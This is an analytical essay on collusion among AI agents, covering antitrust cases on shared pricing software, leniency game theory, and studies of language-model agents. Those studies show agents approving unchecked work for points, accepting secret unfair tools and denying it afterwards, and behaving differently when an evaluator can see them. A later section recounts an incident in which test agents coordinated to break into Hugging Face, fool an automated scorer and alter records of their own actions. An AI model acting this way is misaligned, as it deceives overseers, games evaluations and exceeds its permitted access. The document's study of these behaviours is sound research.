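Many recent US cases involve competitors that use the same software supplier. Lawyers compare this arrangement to a wheel, with the supplier as the hub and its customers as the spokes. The supplier can pass information between companies that never speak to each other.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests complained that several hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had licensed the same pricing software. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled for the defendants in August 2025, holding that the separate licences did not restrain competition between the hotels, which remained free to reject the recommended prices. The guests had not claimed that the software gave the hotels one another's confidential information, so the hotels' use of the same program was not enough to establish a violation of competition law.

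In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. It alleged that landlords gave the company private data about their leases, which RealPage used to recommend rents to their competitors. In a settlement the department proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed not to use competitors' private data when calculating rents, though it could train its models on such data once it was at least twelve months old. The company did not admit wrongdoing. Separately, more than two dozen landlords and property managers agreed in 2025 to pay over $141 million to settle tenants' claims.

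These terms resemble an attempt to lengthen k in the cartel condition. A landlord whose software has only old data can't respond quickly when a competitor cuts its rents. But the settlement does not stop a program from reading publicly advertised rents, and Anthropic's agents needed only public prices.

California amended its main competition statute with effect from 1 January 2026. The new provisions cover a *common pricing algorithm*, a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. It is illegal to use or supply one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or to coerce someone into adopting the price it recommends. A complaint also no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action, which makes it easier to start a lawsuit. Two shops that give the same language model each other's prices might well be using a common pricing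 algorithm, but they would break these provisions only if there were also a conspiracy or coercion.

New York's statute, in force since 15 December 2025, is narrower but stricter. It applies only to housing, and only to software that collects data from two or more landlords and uses it to recommend rents or other terms. The statute still prohibits agreements but requires much less evidence of one, because it treats a landlord that knowingly or recklessly sets rents on such a recommendation as having made an unlawful agreement, even without contacting another landlord.

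Under the European guidelines, competitors may breach Article 101 by exchanging sensitive information through a shared pricing tool, even if they never contact each other directly. A firm that uses its own program to follow public prices is at less risk, because it is adapting to its rivals independently.

### Rewarding the first to confess

Cartels keep few records that outsiders can see, so authorities try to get their members to confess. Under a *leniency programme*, the first company to report a cartel and provide evidence escapes the fine and, in the United States, criminal prosecution too. Companies that come forward later get smaller reductions or none. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion. Idowu and colleagues report that MAN, the member that had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion.

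Suppose companies A and B each face a fine of 100 and expect 30 in future profit if the cartel continues. If neither confesses, the authority discovers the cartel with probability p. If both confess, each has an even chance of being first. The table gives A's expected payoff, then B's.

| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 30 − 100p, 30 − 100p | −100, 0 |
| **A confesses** | 0, −100 | −50, −50 |

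If p is 0.1, each company expects 20 if both stay silent and 0 if it alone confesses. A should therefore stay silent if it trusts B to do the same. If it expects B to confess, it should confess too, because −50 is better than −100. If an investigation raises p to 0.5, silence is worth −20 even when B can be trusted, so A does better by confessing whatever B does. The same is true of B, so each hurries to confess first. Confessing becomes the better choice whatever the other company does once p exceeds 0.3. Without leniency, a company that confessed would pay 100, so it would have no reason to come forward.

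The software agents in Vending-Bench seem to be good candidates for this approach. They wrote emails that could serve as evidence, and a fine deducted from an agent's bank balance would count against its objective. Immunity would not benefit an agent that ignores its owner's fines, but it would benefit the owner, who could search the agent's records and report the cartel.

Leniency is least useful in the cases competition law already struggles with. Agents that match public prices may have no emails to hand over, and Idowu and colleagues point out that an agent may have learned to collude without having anything like knowledge that it is colluding. They also warn that agents could file false reports about competitors, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards.

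A further problem is that the race to confess may never start between copies of the same model. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. If A and B are copies and A expects B to do whatever A does, A will compare joint silence with joint confession. With the payoffs above, joint silence is better unless p is above 0.8.

Idowu and colleagues describe a rule that Banerjee proposed in 2023. The authority promises to top up the revenue of the first seller to cut its price if the others then punish it with cuts of their own, and the seller doesn't have to confess. In the bottled-water example, suppose the authority guarantees £60 a day to the first shop that cuts its price. That shop would make almost £120 on the first day and no less than its share of the cartel's profit afterwards, so cutting would be more profitable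 than colluding at any discount factor. Each shop therefore has a reason to cut first. In theory, the price falls to the competitive level and the authority never pays anything.

The rule is clever, but it depends on the authority being able to tell punishment from competition. A shop that cuts its prices in response to a rival's cut is often doing what buyers want. If the authority treated that as punishment, it would subsidise whoever cut prices first in an ordinary market.

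### Other anti-cartel tools

Authorities can also make a market less suitable for collusion. In a sealed-bid auction, a cartel member can undercut the others and win the contract before they find out, whereas an open auction lets them respond at once. Idowu and colleagues suggest similar designs for agents, such as delaying information about competitors' actions or reporting only averages. Delaying information is consistent with the cartel condition, since it raises k. These designs are hard to use in shops, because buyers need current prices and a rival's program can see whatever buyers see.

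Announcements that are of little use to buyers may be easier to restrict. The European Commission was concerned that container-shipping companies were signalling to one another by publicly announcing price increases they were not bound to make. In 2016 the companies agreed to stop publishing such intentions. A marketplace for agents could likewise let them post prices they must honour but not messages about what they might charge next month.

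New competitors can also disrupt an arrangement. Three French mobile operators avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered in 2012 and pushed them to launch low-cost brands. A marketplace can easily admit new agents, but they will disrupt a cartel less if they run on the same model as its members. Idowu and colleagues cite Keppo and co-authors (2025), who found that both a larger number and a wider variety of algorithms reduced collusion among language-model agents.

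Software is easier to audit than a conversation between two managers. An auditor can keep every message and price, then replay a program's decisions without the messages. Checking whether the price changes could help establish whether communication caused it. Companies that bid for public contracts often have to certify that they haven't consulted their competitors, and a similar certificate for an agent could come with its logs. These measures would make real agreements harder to hide, though parallel pricing alone still wouldn't count as an agreement.

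Penalties carry over to pricing agents only if they affect what the agents do. Chica and co-authors (2024), whose work Idowu and colleagues describe, added a penalty to the learning rule of simulated pricing programs whenever a price exceeded the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty grew, and large penalties almost eliminated it. Such a penalty is too crude for most real markets, where a seller may charge more than average because its product is better. It also requires access to the learning process, which a competition authority seldom has. Once a language model is finished, an authority has to rely on the prospect of punishment, while the developer is better placed to change the model's behavior. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models did, and called the model a step forward in alignment.

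## Whether collusion stops when it stops paying

Cartel members collude for money, so a fine that takes away their gains can break up the cartel. Language-model agents that collude because they expect a reward should likewise stop once the reward disappears. But they may also collude because they have done so before, or because they don't understand the rule they are breaking very well, and then removing the reward may change little. Three studies from 2026 help distinguish these explanations.

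### Approving work without checking it

In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026), Shi, Zhang and Yang studied pairs of agents that check each other's work over ten rounds. In each round, each agent does its own task, such as testing a short program for bugs or searching a database. The agents then exchange messages about their work, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. They remember all earlier rounds.

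An agent may accept only if it has received its partner's complete log, a record of every step the partner took. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same game and explains why the complete log never arrives. Each agent can send at most 1,000 characters, in five messages of up to 200 each, while a log usually has between 3,000 and 17,000. The rule therefore requires every agent to reject.

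The reward favours accepting the partner's work. Both agents earn 10 points for each verdict that matches the facts. If p is the probability that the partner's work is correct, a verdict earns 10p on average if the agent accepts and 10(1 − p) if it rejects. Qwen3.6-27B, the model Luo and colleagues studied most closely, got 87% of its tasks right. With p at 0.87, each agent can expect the following points per round.

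| | B rejects | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **A rejects** | 2.6 | 10 |
| **A accepts** | 10 | 17.4 |

A earns 7.4 more by accepting, whatever B does. An agent in this game gains by breaking the rule even if its partner doesn't, so it doesn't need to trust its partner or be repaid. A cartel is different because each member would gain by cheating while the others kept to the deal. The researchers call a round collusive when both agents accept.

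Ten models played the game, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude and Gemini. According to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, collusion appeared in 94% of the sequences and became the norm in 79%, and both agents accepted in 66% of all rounds. When Luo and colleagues rescored ten of the original 50 task sequences, Gemma 4 31B colluded in 14% of rounds and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 85%. Claude Opus 4.6 solved more of its own tasks than any other model but still colluded in 82% of rounds.

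Rzeczpospolita describes three routes to collusion. In 90% of trials with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the agents bargained openly and agreed that since the log wouldn't fit, they would both accept and collect the points. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the most common route (62.5%) was for one agent to accept first and earn points, and for the other to follow. With Claude Opus 4.6, both agents usually (68%) decided to disregard the rule without discussing it. Only the Gemini agents made a deal, while the Claude agents were more like the two drivers who each find the same quicker way to work.

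Most of the work that the agents accepted was correct, since the models solved between 85% and 94% of their tasks. The rule-breaking still mattered, because a principal who relied on the agents' approvals would have had almost no protection against mistakes. In Luo and colleagues' own run of Qwen3.6-27B, the agents accepted 145 of 200 pieces of work. The published percentages imply that they accepted 124 of the 174 correct pieces and 21 of the 26 wrong ones.

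### Points as pay or as feedback

In Luo and colleagues' runs, the agents began by following the rule, and none accepted in the first round. An agent that rejected correct work then received feedback that its verdict was wrong, which happened after 91% of Qwen3.6-27B's rejections. Each agent also wrote itself a private note after every round. In 78% of the notes written after this feedback, the agent relaxed the rule, for example by concluding that a good summary should be enough. Agents that relaxed the rule in their notes accepted in the next round 72% of the time.

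Some of the agents' reasoning sounds like calculation. One agent quoted in Rzeczpospolita, built on Qwen3.8-27B, recognised that its instructions required it to reject, decided they were only guidance, and accepted in order to maximise its gain.

When the researchers gave agents points for every acceptance, whether or not the work was correct, collusion by Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72% to zero. An agent interested only in points should have accepted more often. According to the newspaper Rzeczpospolita, the agents broke the rule only when they could justify it by the higher goal of judging the work correctly. If so, the original points mattered partly as feedback on which verdicts were good. Points for every acceptance give no such feedback and may look like a bribe. This evidence is weak on its own, because it comes from one model and a newspaper's account.

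### When the reward ends

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) began with pairs of agents that were already colluding. He used a shorter version of the game, with only code-checking tasks and two messages per agent in each round. Once both agents had accepted in two rounds, he saved the pair's history and resumed it several times, changing one thing each time. He used 15 histories from each of three models. The table shows the share of later rounds in which both agents accepted.

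| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point fine | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point fine, with the reason | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and one agent is new | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward continues and one agent is new | 33% | 79% | 49% |
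| Reward stops and both memories are erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ending the reward did not reliably end the collusion. Even for GPT-6-Luna, which colluded less after the notice, collusion fell in only 8 of its 15 histories, so the drop could be chance. Also removing the instruction to maximise reward made no further difference. Pairs that had never received any reward didn't collude once in ten rounds, so the reward was needed to start the collusion but not to keep it going.

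This is weaker evidence against calculation than it may seem. Once the points stop, an agent neither gains nor loses by accepting, so one that cared only about points would have no preference. The persistence is still surprising because the rule had not changed, and new agents with nothing to gain followed it.

The fine tests more directly whether agents are calculating, because it makes rejection the better choice. An agent that accepts correct work without the log earns 10 points and loses 10 to the fine, which leaves it with 0, the same as for rejecting. When the work is wrong, it loses 10 by accepting and earns 10 by rejecting. Rejecting is therefore never worse and is sometimes 20 points better. But an agent learning from experience would see that advantage only when its partner made a mistake, and the test lasted four rounds, so some agents may not have discovered it.

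Cahyono fined other agents the same amount but also explained that they had broken the rule by accepting without the log. GPT-6-Luna then colluded less in all 15 histories. The explanation seems to have affected it more than the loss of points did, which fits the idea that it treated the points as feedback. DeepSeek and Gemini mostly kept colluding, and the fall in Gemini's rate could be due to chance.

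### A new partner

If two agents are exchanging approvals, one should stop when the other no longer returns them. Cahyono tested this by erasing one agent's memory, in effect replacing it with a new agent. With the reward switched off, the new agent never accepted its partner's work, so the pair no longer colluded. The agent that kept its memory still accepted the new agent's unchecked work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. Telling GPT-6-Luna that it had a new partner made no difference.

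Like the unrewarded favours in FavorBench, these approvals continued with nothing given in return. Cahyono contrasts them with the learned collusion of simple pricing programs, which breaks down when a program meets a new rival, because each program's strategy is fitted to the rival it trained with. The language models applied what they had learned to any partner. The new partner still had some influence. Beside their old partners, the remaining agents had accepted 88% of the time with GPT-6-Luna and every time with Gemini.

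When the reward continued, the new agent soon learned to accept too. The table shows the number of runs in which both agents accepted at least twice within five rounds.

| Model | One experienced colluder and one new agent | Two new agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 15 of 30 | 2 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

Even when the replacement was a different model, collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs. An operator who replaces one agent but leaves the reward in place may therefore soon have another colluding pair.

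### What the agents remembered

Erasing both agents' memories ended collusion in every history, and Rzeczpospolita reports that it also ended collusion in Shi, Zhang and Yang's study. Erasing part of the memory had less predictable effects. In Cahyono's tests, GPT-6-Luna stopped colluding when it lost its past messages, and its collusion rate fell to 26% when it lost the reasons it had given for its verdicts. DeepSeek colluded in at least 99% of rounds whichever part was missing. Gemini's rate fell to 45% without the messages but stayed at 90% or more without the private notes or the reasons.

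Two further tests count against the simplest explanation, that the agents copied what they had done before. In one, Cahyono took histories from before the pair had colluded, when the agents had mostly rejected, and changed the rule to let them rely on a summary. Agents copying themselves would have kept rejecting, but 88 of the 90 first verdicts were acceptances.

The other test was a small pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories. After the reward stopped, the agents could remember only their last five rounds, so the rewarded rounds gradually dropped out of memory. They colluded in 24% of the first five unrewarded rounds and in none of the next five. With full memory, they colluded in 72% of rounds in both periods. Remembering that they had recently accepted without a reward was not enough to keep the agents accepting.

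The agents' behavior is better described as following precedent than as imitation, because they seem to have relied on a record of acceptances that had earned points. Similarly, a clerk who finds a file of decisions that a manager praised may follow them after the manager leaves, but would give less weight to decisions that nobody had reviewed.

### Rules that hold while breaking them pays

An operator could leave the reward in place and add a penalty for approving wrong work. Luo and colleagues worked out how large it would have to be. Suppose that a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong verdict costs 1, and accepting wrong work costs a further λ. Accepting without evidence is then worth p − (1 − p)(1 + λ) on average, and rejecting is worth (1 − p) − p. Rejecting is better only if

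λ > (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

The extra penalty must exceed about 11 points when p is 0.87 and 36 points when p is 0.95. As the agents become more reliable, the penalty applies less often, so it has to be larger.

Luo and colleagues instead trained Qwen3.6-27B with a separate reward. The model lost 1 point for accepting work without the log, even if the work was correct, and received 0 for rejecting it without the log. When the complete log arrived, the model gained 1 point for a correct verdict and lost 1 for a wrong one. It also gained points for solving its own tasks, so that it would not get worse at them.

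After 192 training games, the model's collusion fell from 65% of rounds to 1% on task sequences it had not trained on. The game's points and feedback were unchanged, and accepting was still rewarded. Because the trained agents rejected more often, they were told 164 times that a rejection had been wrong, compared with 50 times for the untrained agents. They sometimes still wrote notes that relaxed the rule, but accepted after only 9% of those notes. When paired with an untrained partner that kept accepting, a trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts.

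This shows that an agent can keep to a rule in a setting where breaking it earns more. Incentives still played a part, since Luo and colleagues used rewards in training to instil the new behaviour. They trained the model on one kind of rule. Its behaviour held when they reworded the rule or changed the message limit, but whether it would hold for a different rule is unknown.

### Advantages described as unfair

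All the agents considered so far began with a rule and drifted away from it. In Zeng and Rudzicz's study, which used the card and apple-picking games described earlier, an agent decided at the outset whether to accept a secret tool, so it had no earlier acceptance to treat as precedent.

Of the twelve models, only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the tools when told the tools were unfair. Because an alliance required both models to agree, these refusals could also block other models' alliances. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 nearly always chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their partner for secret hints, so only 3% and 5% of their offers, respectively, led to an alliance.

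To test whether the models were colluding in order to win, Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise points and survival. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, and DeepSeek-R1's to 24%, so both seem to have been weighing the advantage to some extent. But GPT-4.1 still accepted the private message channel every time, and none of the eight open-weight models changed its answers. The scoring rules stayed in the prompt, so the models may still have been trying to win.

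The description of the tool often mattered more. This table gives acceptance rates for the private message channel.

| Model | Called unfair | Neutral description | With ethical concerns | With ethical concerns and possible penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 0% |
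| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 81% | 42% |

An ethical warning, with no mention of a penalty, was enough to stop GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 from accepting the offer in nearly all cases. Mistral-7B accepted about half as often when a penalty was possible as when the offer raised only ethical concerns, as an agent weighing its own gains and losses might.

Zeng and Rudzicz also examined why two models refused. Qwen2.5-72B always accepted comparable tools when the offer said they were fair and open to everyone, so it could tell the offers apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the fair tools too, so unfairness can't have been its only reason. Removing only the word "unfair" didn't change its answer, nor did removing the statement that the game's designer had provided the tool. It accepted only when the whole description was neutral. Zeng and Rudzicz think that when models refuse like this, they are reacting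 to obvious signs of harm in the wording without much considering what the tool would do. They didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits the abrupt changes in the table.

The researchers offered the tool ten times in a row, each time with stronger ethical objections to accepting it, including data showing that other players' scores fell by more than 80%. GPT-4.1's acceptance rate fell to 40%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 accepted every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a similar series of arguments for accepting the tool and refused every time.

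Newer models gave less uniform answers. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted hints described as unfair in 68% of trials. The rate fell to 36% when the prompt mentioned an evaluator who could inspect the model's decision, and returned to 68% when the evaluator couldn't, so the model appears to have responded to the risk of being caught. Claude Sonnet 5, however, refused even neutrally described tools whenever the prompt mentioned an evaluator, including one who couldn't see its decision.

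Zeng and Rudzicz then asked agents that had accepted a secret tool whether they had done so. The agents denied it in 72 of 456 cases, and nearly all the denials came when the questioner could see only the agent's own report. A 10-point penalty for agents found to have accepted a tool had no consistent effect on denials, although a calculating agent would also have denied it more often under the penalty. GPT-5.5's denials about the message channel fell from 47% to 13% when the penalty applied.

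### Knowing a rule and setting it aside

The agents in the checking game followed the rule at first and could state what it required, so simple misunderstanding doesn't explain what happened. In another pilot with GPT-6-Luna, Cahyono had an auditor ask each agent after its verdict whether the complete log had arrived. If the agent admitted that it hadn't, its partner would lose 10 points. The colluding agents had accepted 50 of 60 pieces of work, yet all 60 of their answers to the auditor were truthful.

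When a partner admitted that its answer might be wrong and asked for approval anyway, the agents accepted wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases. They would have accepted it more often if they had been colluding out of loyalty. They seem instead to have decided that a convincing summary was good enough, and they did not hide that decision or the missing log.

The checking game therefore best supports learned precedent as the explanation. The agents learned from rewards to reinterpret the rule, and their memory of those rewards preserved the new interpretation. Simple calculation explains fairly well why the collusion started, but less well why it persisted. The secret tools are a different case, because agents accepted them with no past practice to follow. A wish to win explains some of those choices, but many models' answers depended on whether the offer contained a warning. *Colosseum* would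 not reveal this difference, because its designer provides the private channel and the agents never choose whether to have one.

### Rules that nobody can follow

Suppose an office forbids a clerk to approve invoices without the original receipts, but the receipts can't be delivered. Each time he rejects a genuine invoice, he is told he made the wrong decision. If he starts approving invoices based on their descriptions, few people would call it a conspiracy. He could ask his manager what to do, though, whereas the agents could only choose between two verdicts. Their instructions gave the rule priority by telling them to maximise reward while complying with it, but the feedback after each round didn't depend on whether they had complied.

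Cahyono accepts that the agents adapted reasonably when they started relying on summaries, but he finds it harder to justify their continuing after the reward stopped. Even then, nobody had told them that their earlier approvals were wrong, except in the version where the fine came with an explanation.

He also repaired the fault that had made the rule impossible to follow. He told colluding agents that complete logs could now be sent, and gave them faulty work to review. GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek accepted none of their 45 faulty pieces, and Gemini accepted 2 of 45. Agents with no memory of colluding accepted none. The repair worked at once, and nobody had to detect the collusion first. The test shows that the agents used the evidence when they had it, but not whether they would have insisted on receiving it.

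The results may also depend on the task. When Cahyono repeated most of the tests on five GPT-6-Luna histories with database searches, the pairs again kept colluding after the reward stopped without notice, in 12 of 25 rounds, but they colluded in only 1 of 25 when he told them it had stopped. All his main histories also came from pairs that had colluded within ten rounds, so the results may overstate how persistent collusion is among pairs that start more slowly.

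An impossible rule doesn't explain all of this behavior, however. Luo and colleagues also ran a version in which the complete log could be sent. By the more lenient of two checks, untrained Qwen3.6-27B agents still failed to deliver it in 37% of cases, and their partners accepted the work in nearly all of those. Some partners may have received most of the log, but they could have followed the rule by rejecting the work, and the senders could have sent the whole log.

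## Secrecy, disapproval and the cases on which definitions disagree

The agents that approved each other's unchecked work admitted it when an auditor asked. Some people would say they weren't colluding, because collusion is a secret agreement. Others would say it depends on whether anyone objects to what the agents did, because collusion is any cooperation that people don't want.

### Collusion as a secret agreement

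Dictionaries commonly define collusion as secret agreement or cooperation, and many add that its purpose is illegal or deceitful. Under a definition based on secrecy, two agents that divide a programming job are cooperating if they would readily tell an outsider about it, but colluding if they arrange it on a message board they want to keep hidden.

An auditor can apply this test by asking the agents what they have arranged and comparing their answers with the records, without calculating gains and losses or choosing a baseline.

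The secrecy view also handles a case that is awkward for the definition based on victims. Suppose that agent U tries to break into a company's data centre while agent M monitors it. M can cooperate with U by keeping quiet, or with the company by reporting U. If M reports U, the company shuts U down and gains 10, M gains 1 for a correct report, and U loses 5. Compared with silence, reporting makes M and the company better off at U's expense, so the definition based on victims classes it as weakly collusive. On the secrecy view, M colludes only if it hides something. Silence would hide the attack from the company, but reporting U hides nothing as long as M also tells U about the report.

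Under that last condition, a monitor that reported U without warning it would be colluding with the company, although most companies would want such a monitor, since U might destroy the evidence if it knew. Limiting the definition to secrets kept from a principal would avoid this, but then two agents whose owners order them to fix prices would not be colluding, because the owners know about it. Including secrets kept from buyers would cover these agents, but also every confidential negotiation between two companies.

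*Collusion is a major concern* defines collusion as coordination "to bypass adversarial payoff matrices", which are rewards that set agents against one another. This definition can separate M's two choices without mentioning secrecy. The company rewards M for catching U, so M's silence would defeat the purpose of the reward and its report would serve it. The definition also suits rival sellers, but it works less well for agents that are not opponents and are merely supposed to work alone.

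Secrecy also doesn't always match what people mean by collusion. Friends who plan a surprise party keep it secret, but people wouldn't normally call that collusion. Two bakers who agreed on the price of bread and announced the agreement in their shop windows would hide nothing, but their customers would still pay too much and competition law would still prohibit the agreement.

### Collusion as unwanted cooperation

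Both sides can quote Hammond and colleagues, who mention secrecy when they describe collusion in general but not when they define AI collusion as "unwanted cooperation between AI systems". Elsewhere they write "undesirable cooperation". Their diagram of how groups of agents can fail first separates cases by whether cooperation is desirable. It lists collusion as the possible failure when cooperation is undesirable, and miscoordination (between agents with the same objective) and conflict (between agents with different objectives) as the possible failures when it is desirable.

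The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Collusion*, a page about research the foundation wants to fund, similarly uses the phrase "undesired cooperation". This isn't independent support, because the foundation also published Hammond and colleagues' report.

"Unwanted" and "undesirable" can differ in meaning. If two shop owners tell their agents to fix prices, the owners want the agents to cooperate, but that cooperation is undesirable for their customers. A definition based on what people want therefore has to specify whose wishes count.

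Hammond and colleagues give several reasons why AI collusion may not fit older definitions. A simple pricing program may have no intentions, existing laws may not cover what agents do, and it may be hard to say whether agents are communicating. Agents that share a goal, and so have no reason to compete, may also cooperate on something people don't want.

A stronger version of the disapproval view holds that no neutral description of agents' behaviour can separate collusion from cooperation. Suppose two AI companies agree to slow their research because they fear their next models will be dangerous, and two chip makers agree to slow theirs to save money. In both cases, rivals compete less and customers wait longer for better products. Someone who calls only the chip makers' agreement collusion is relying on a judgement about how dangerous the AI models are. Comparing total gains and losses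 might separate the two agreements, but someone would first have to estimate that danger.

If this view is right, it will be hard to train agents to cooperate without also making them better at colluding. An agent that has learned to divide up work, share notes and follow a coordinator can use the same skills to run a cartel.

The disapproval view gives an agent little guidance in advance. The agent can't ask everyone who might object, and its owner, its customers and the government may disagree with one another. The view also makes "collusion" a poor reason for objecting, because a manager who opposed a deal between two agents on that ground would only be saying that she didn't want them to cooperate.

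### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The fullest outside account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR staff wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research. The report covers a period that OpenAI chose.

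Most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model. They were taking a computer-security test in which each was supposed to work alone and use one particular weakness to break into a program. Many of the tasks were impossible to complete this way, which the test's makers had not intended. Some agents looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another.

Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. In an automated count that METR did not check closely, 97 of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour showed an interest in the scorer, and 21 wanted to help their peers or strengthen the group, with some agents counted under both motives.

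Much of the agents' help earned the helper nothing. They shared discoveries freely and seldom traded favours explicitly. Some took part in experiments that wrecked or ended their own runs but gave the others information. One agent urged another to go ahead with such an experiment, arguing that it had no score left to lose and that the result could save hundreds. In terms of the rule r × b > c, the cost c was close to 0 and the benefit b was large, so even slight concern for the others would have been enough. The agents also had a common goal, since a general way to fool the scorer would have worked for all of them.

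Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did, although METR found one that refused to take part.

According to METR, the agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks at both companies. At least a fifth wanted to alter the records of their own actions, and in the cases METR saw, they wanted to deceive the scorer rather than people. They very rarely reasoned about hiding from people, and the examples were weak. In a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, the example of the most severe cases is an agent that submitted a harmful software change with a misleading description.

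None of the agents alerted a person. Only three to six considered it, and some of those decided it wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it.

These findings are tentative. The investigators had six days to examine more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. They could not rule out clearer examples of agents hiding from people. *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* also points out that a model's written reasoning doesn't necessarily reflect how it reached its answer. An agent might therefore hide something without writing that it meant to.

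Someone who holds the secrecy view could accept METR's finding and conclude that most of the agents didn't collude. The agents would still have broken into a company without permission, which is serious even if it wasn't collusion. Or they could count the agents' attempts to deceive the scorer as secrecy, because people rely on the scorer. A worker who tampers with a time clock deceives his employer even if he thinks only about the clock. One agent also described the message board as a "covert mailbox". Agents that wanted to erase evidence of cheating had reason to hide the board, since it contained much of the same evidence.

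On the disapproval view, the incident is evidence that people call cooperation collusion even when it isn't secret. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes "agents colluding in settings meant to be independent". But he also writes that the agents "secretly coordinated", and his article appeared on the same day as METR's report, so he may have assumed that the agents were hiding more than METR found. METR's list of questions for investigating such incidents is better evidence. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the list has separate questions about whether an agent tried to deceive people and whether copies of the model colluded.

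People can also draw different lessons from the same conduct. Olcott (2026), in *AI for the Common Good?*, acknowledges the danger of agents slipping out of human control but suggests the incident may hold a lesson about solidarity.

The two views should agree on most dangerous cases as long as people can shut agents down, because agents then have to hide any plan that people would stop. That may not have applied in July. Anderson notes that OpenAI had intentionally disabled its monitoring systems for these tests, so the agents had less to hide from. An auditor who looks only for concealment could miss agents that act openly when nobody is watching.

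### Seven cases compared

The table applies the five definitions of collusion to seven cases. *Harm* means the participants gain and somebody else loses. *Departure* means they coordinate on something other than what their principals assigned. *Agreement* means any understanding they reach through contact, although competition law prohibits only agreements that restrict competition. *Secrecy* means they hide the arrangement from a principal or from someone it affects. *Disapproval* means people generally object to the arrangement.

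| Case | Harm | Departure | Agreement | Secrecy | Disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends plan a surprise party | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two friends improve their business plan | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Sellers silently match high prices | Yes | No | No | No | Divided |
| Agents fix prices on their owners' orders | Yes | No | Yes | From buyers | Yes |
| Pairs accept correct but unchecked work | No | Yes | Sometimes | No | Divided |
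| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Mainly from software | Yes |
| A monitor reports another agent | Yes | No | Yes | If it doesn't tell the agent | No |

A surprise party involves a secret agreement, but it harms nobody unless the guest of honour hates birthday parties. In that case, people may also object to it.

Two friends who improve the plan for their jointly owned business may take customers from their rivals, as the bakers who shared an oven did. Most people consider this fair competition.

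When sellers match each other's high prices without communicating, buyers pay as much as they would under a cartel, even though the sellers have no agreement and keep no secret. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that adopting pricing algorithms raised margins by 28% in markets with two sellers. Drivers may call this cheating even if station owners see it as sensible business.

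Only the departure definition clears agents that fix prices on their owners' orders.

The pairs that accepted unchecked work broke a rule, but this harmed nobody when the work was correct. People may disagree about whether to blame them, because the rule was impossible to follow.

The attack harmed Hugging Face, but it is unclear whether the agents gained anything, because METR saw no sign that they found a general way to fool the scorer during the period it examined. The agents clearly departed from their assignment. Whether they acted in secret depends on whether hiding from software counts as secrecy.

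The harm definition counts a monitor's report as collusion unless the baseline excludes whatever the other agent gained by breaking the rules.

Under all five definitions, two purchasing agents that secretly arranged to overcharge both their employers and split the money would be colluding. The definitions differ on cases where one of those features is missing.

### Choosing a definition for the purpose

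Defining collusion as agreement suits a court best because sellers know whether they have made an agreement. *Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020) compares a ban on collusion with a legal maximum price. The maximum would penalise honest sellers with high costs, whereas the ban, if enforced successfully, would allow a high price only when costs required it.

If collusion had to be secret to be illegal, a cartel could escape the law by publishing its terms. Disapproval would be an even worse legal test, because courts could punish sellers for conduct that people came to dislike only afterwards.

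Researchers who measure collusion need a definition that different laboratories would apply in the same way. A definition based on harm works well in markets and games, where researchers can count what buyers or other players lose. One based on departure works better for a team with a joint score. Ratings based on disapproval could vary from one rater to another.

Researchers should also distinguish how well agents can collude from how inclined they are to do it, and the Cooperative AI Foundation asks for tests of both. The agents in *Colosseum* that colluded only on paper, for example, were inclined to collude but achieved little.

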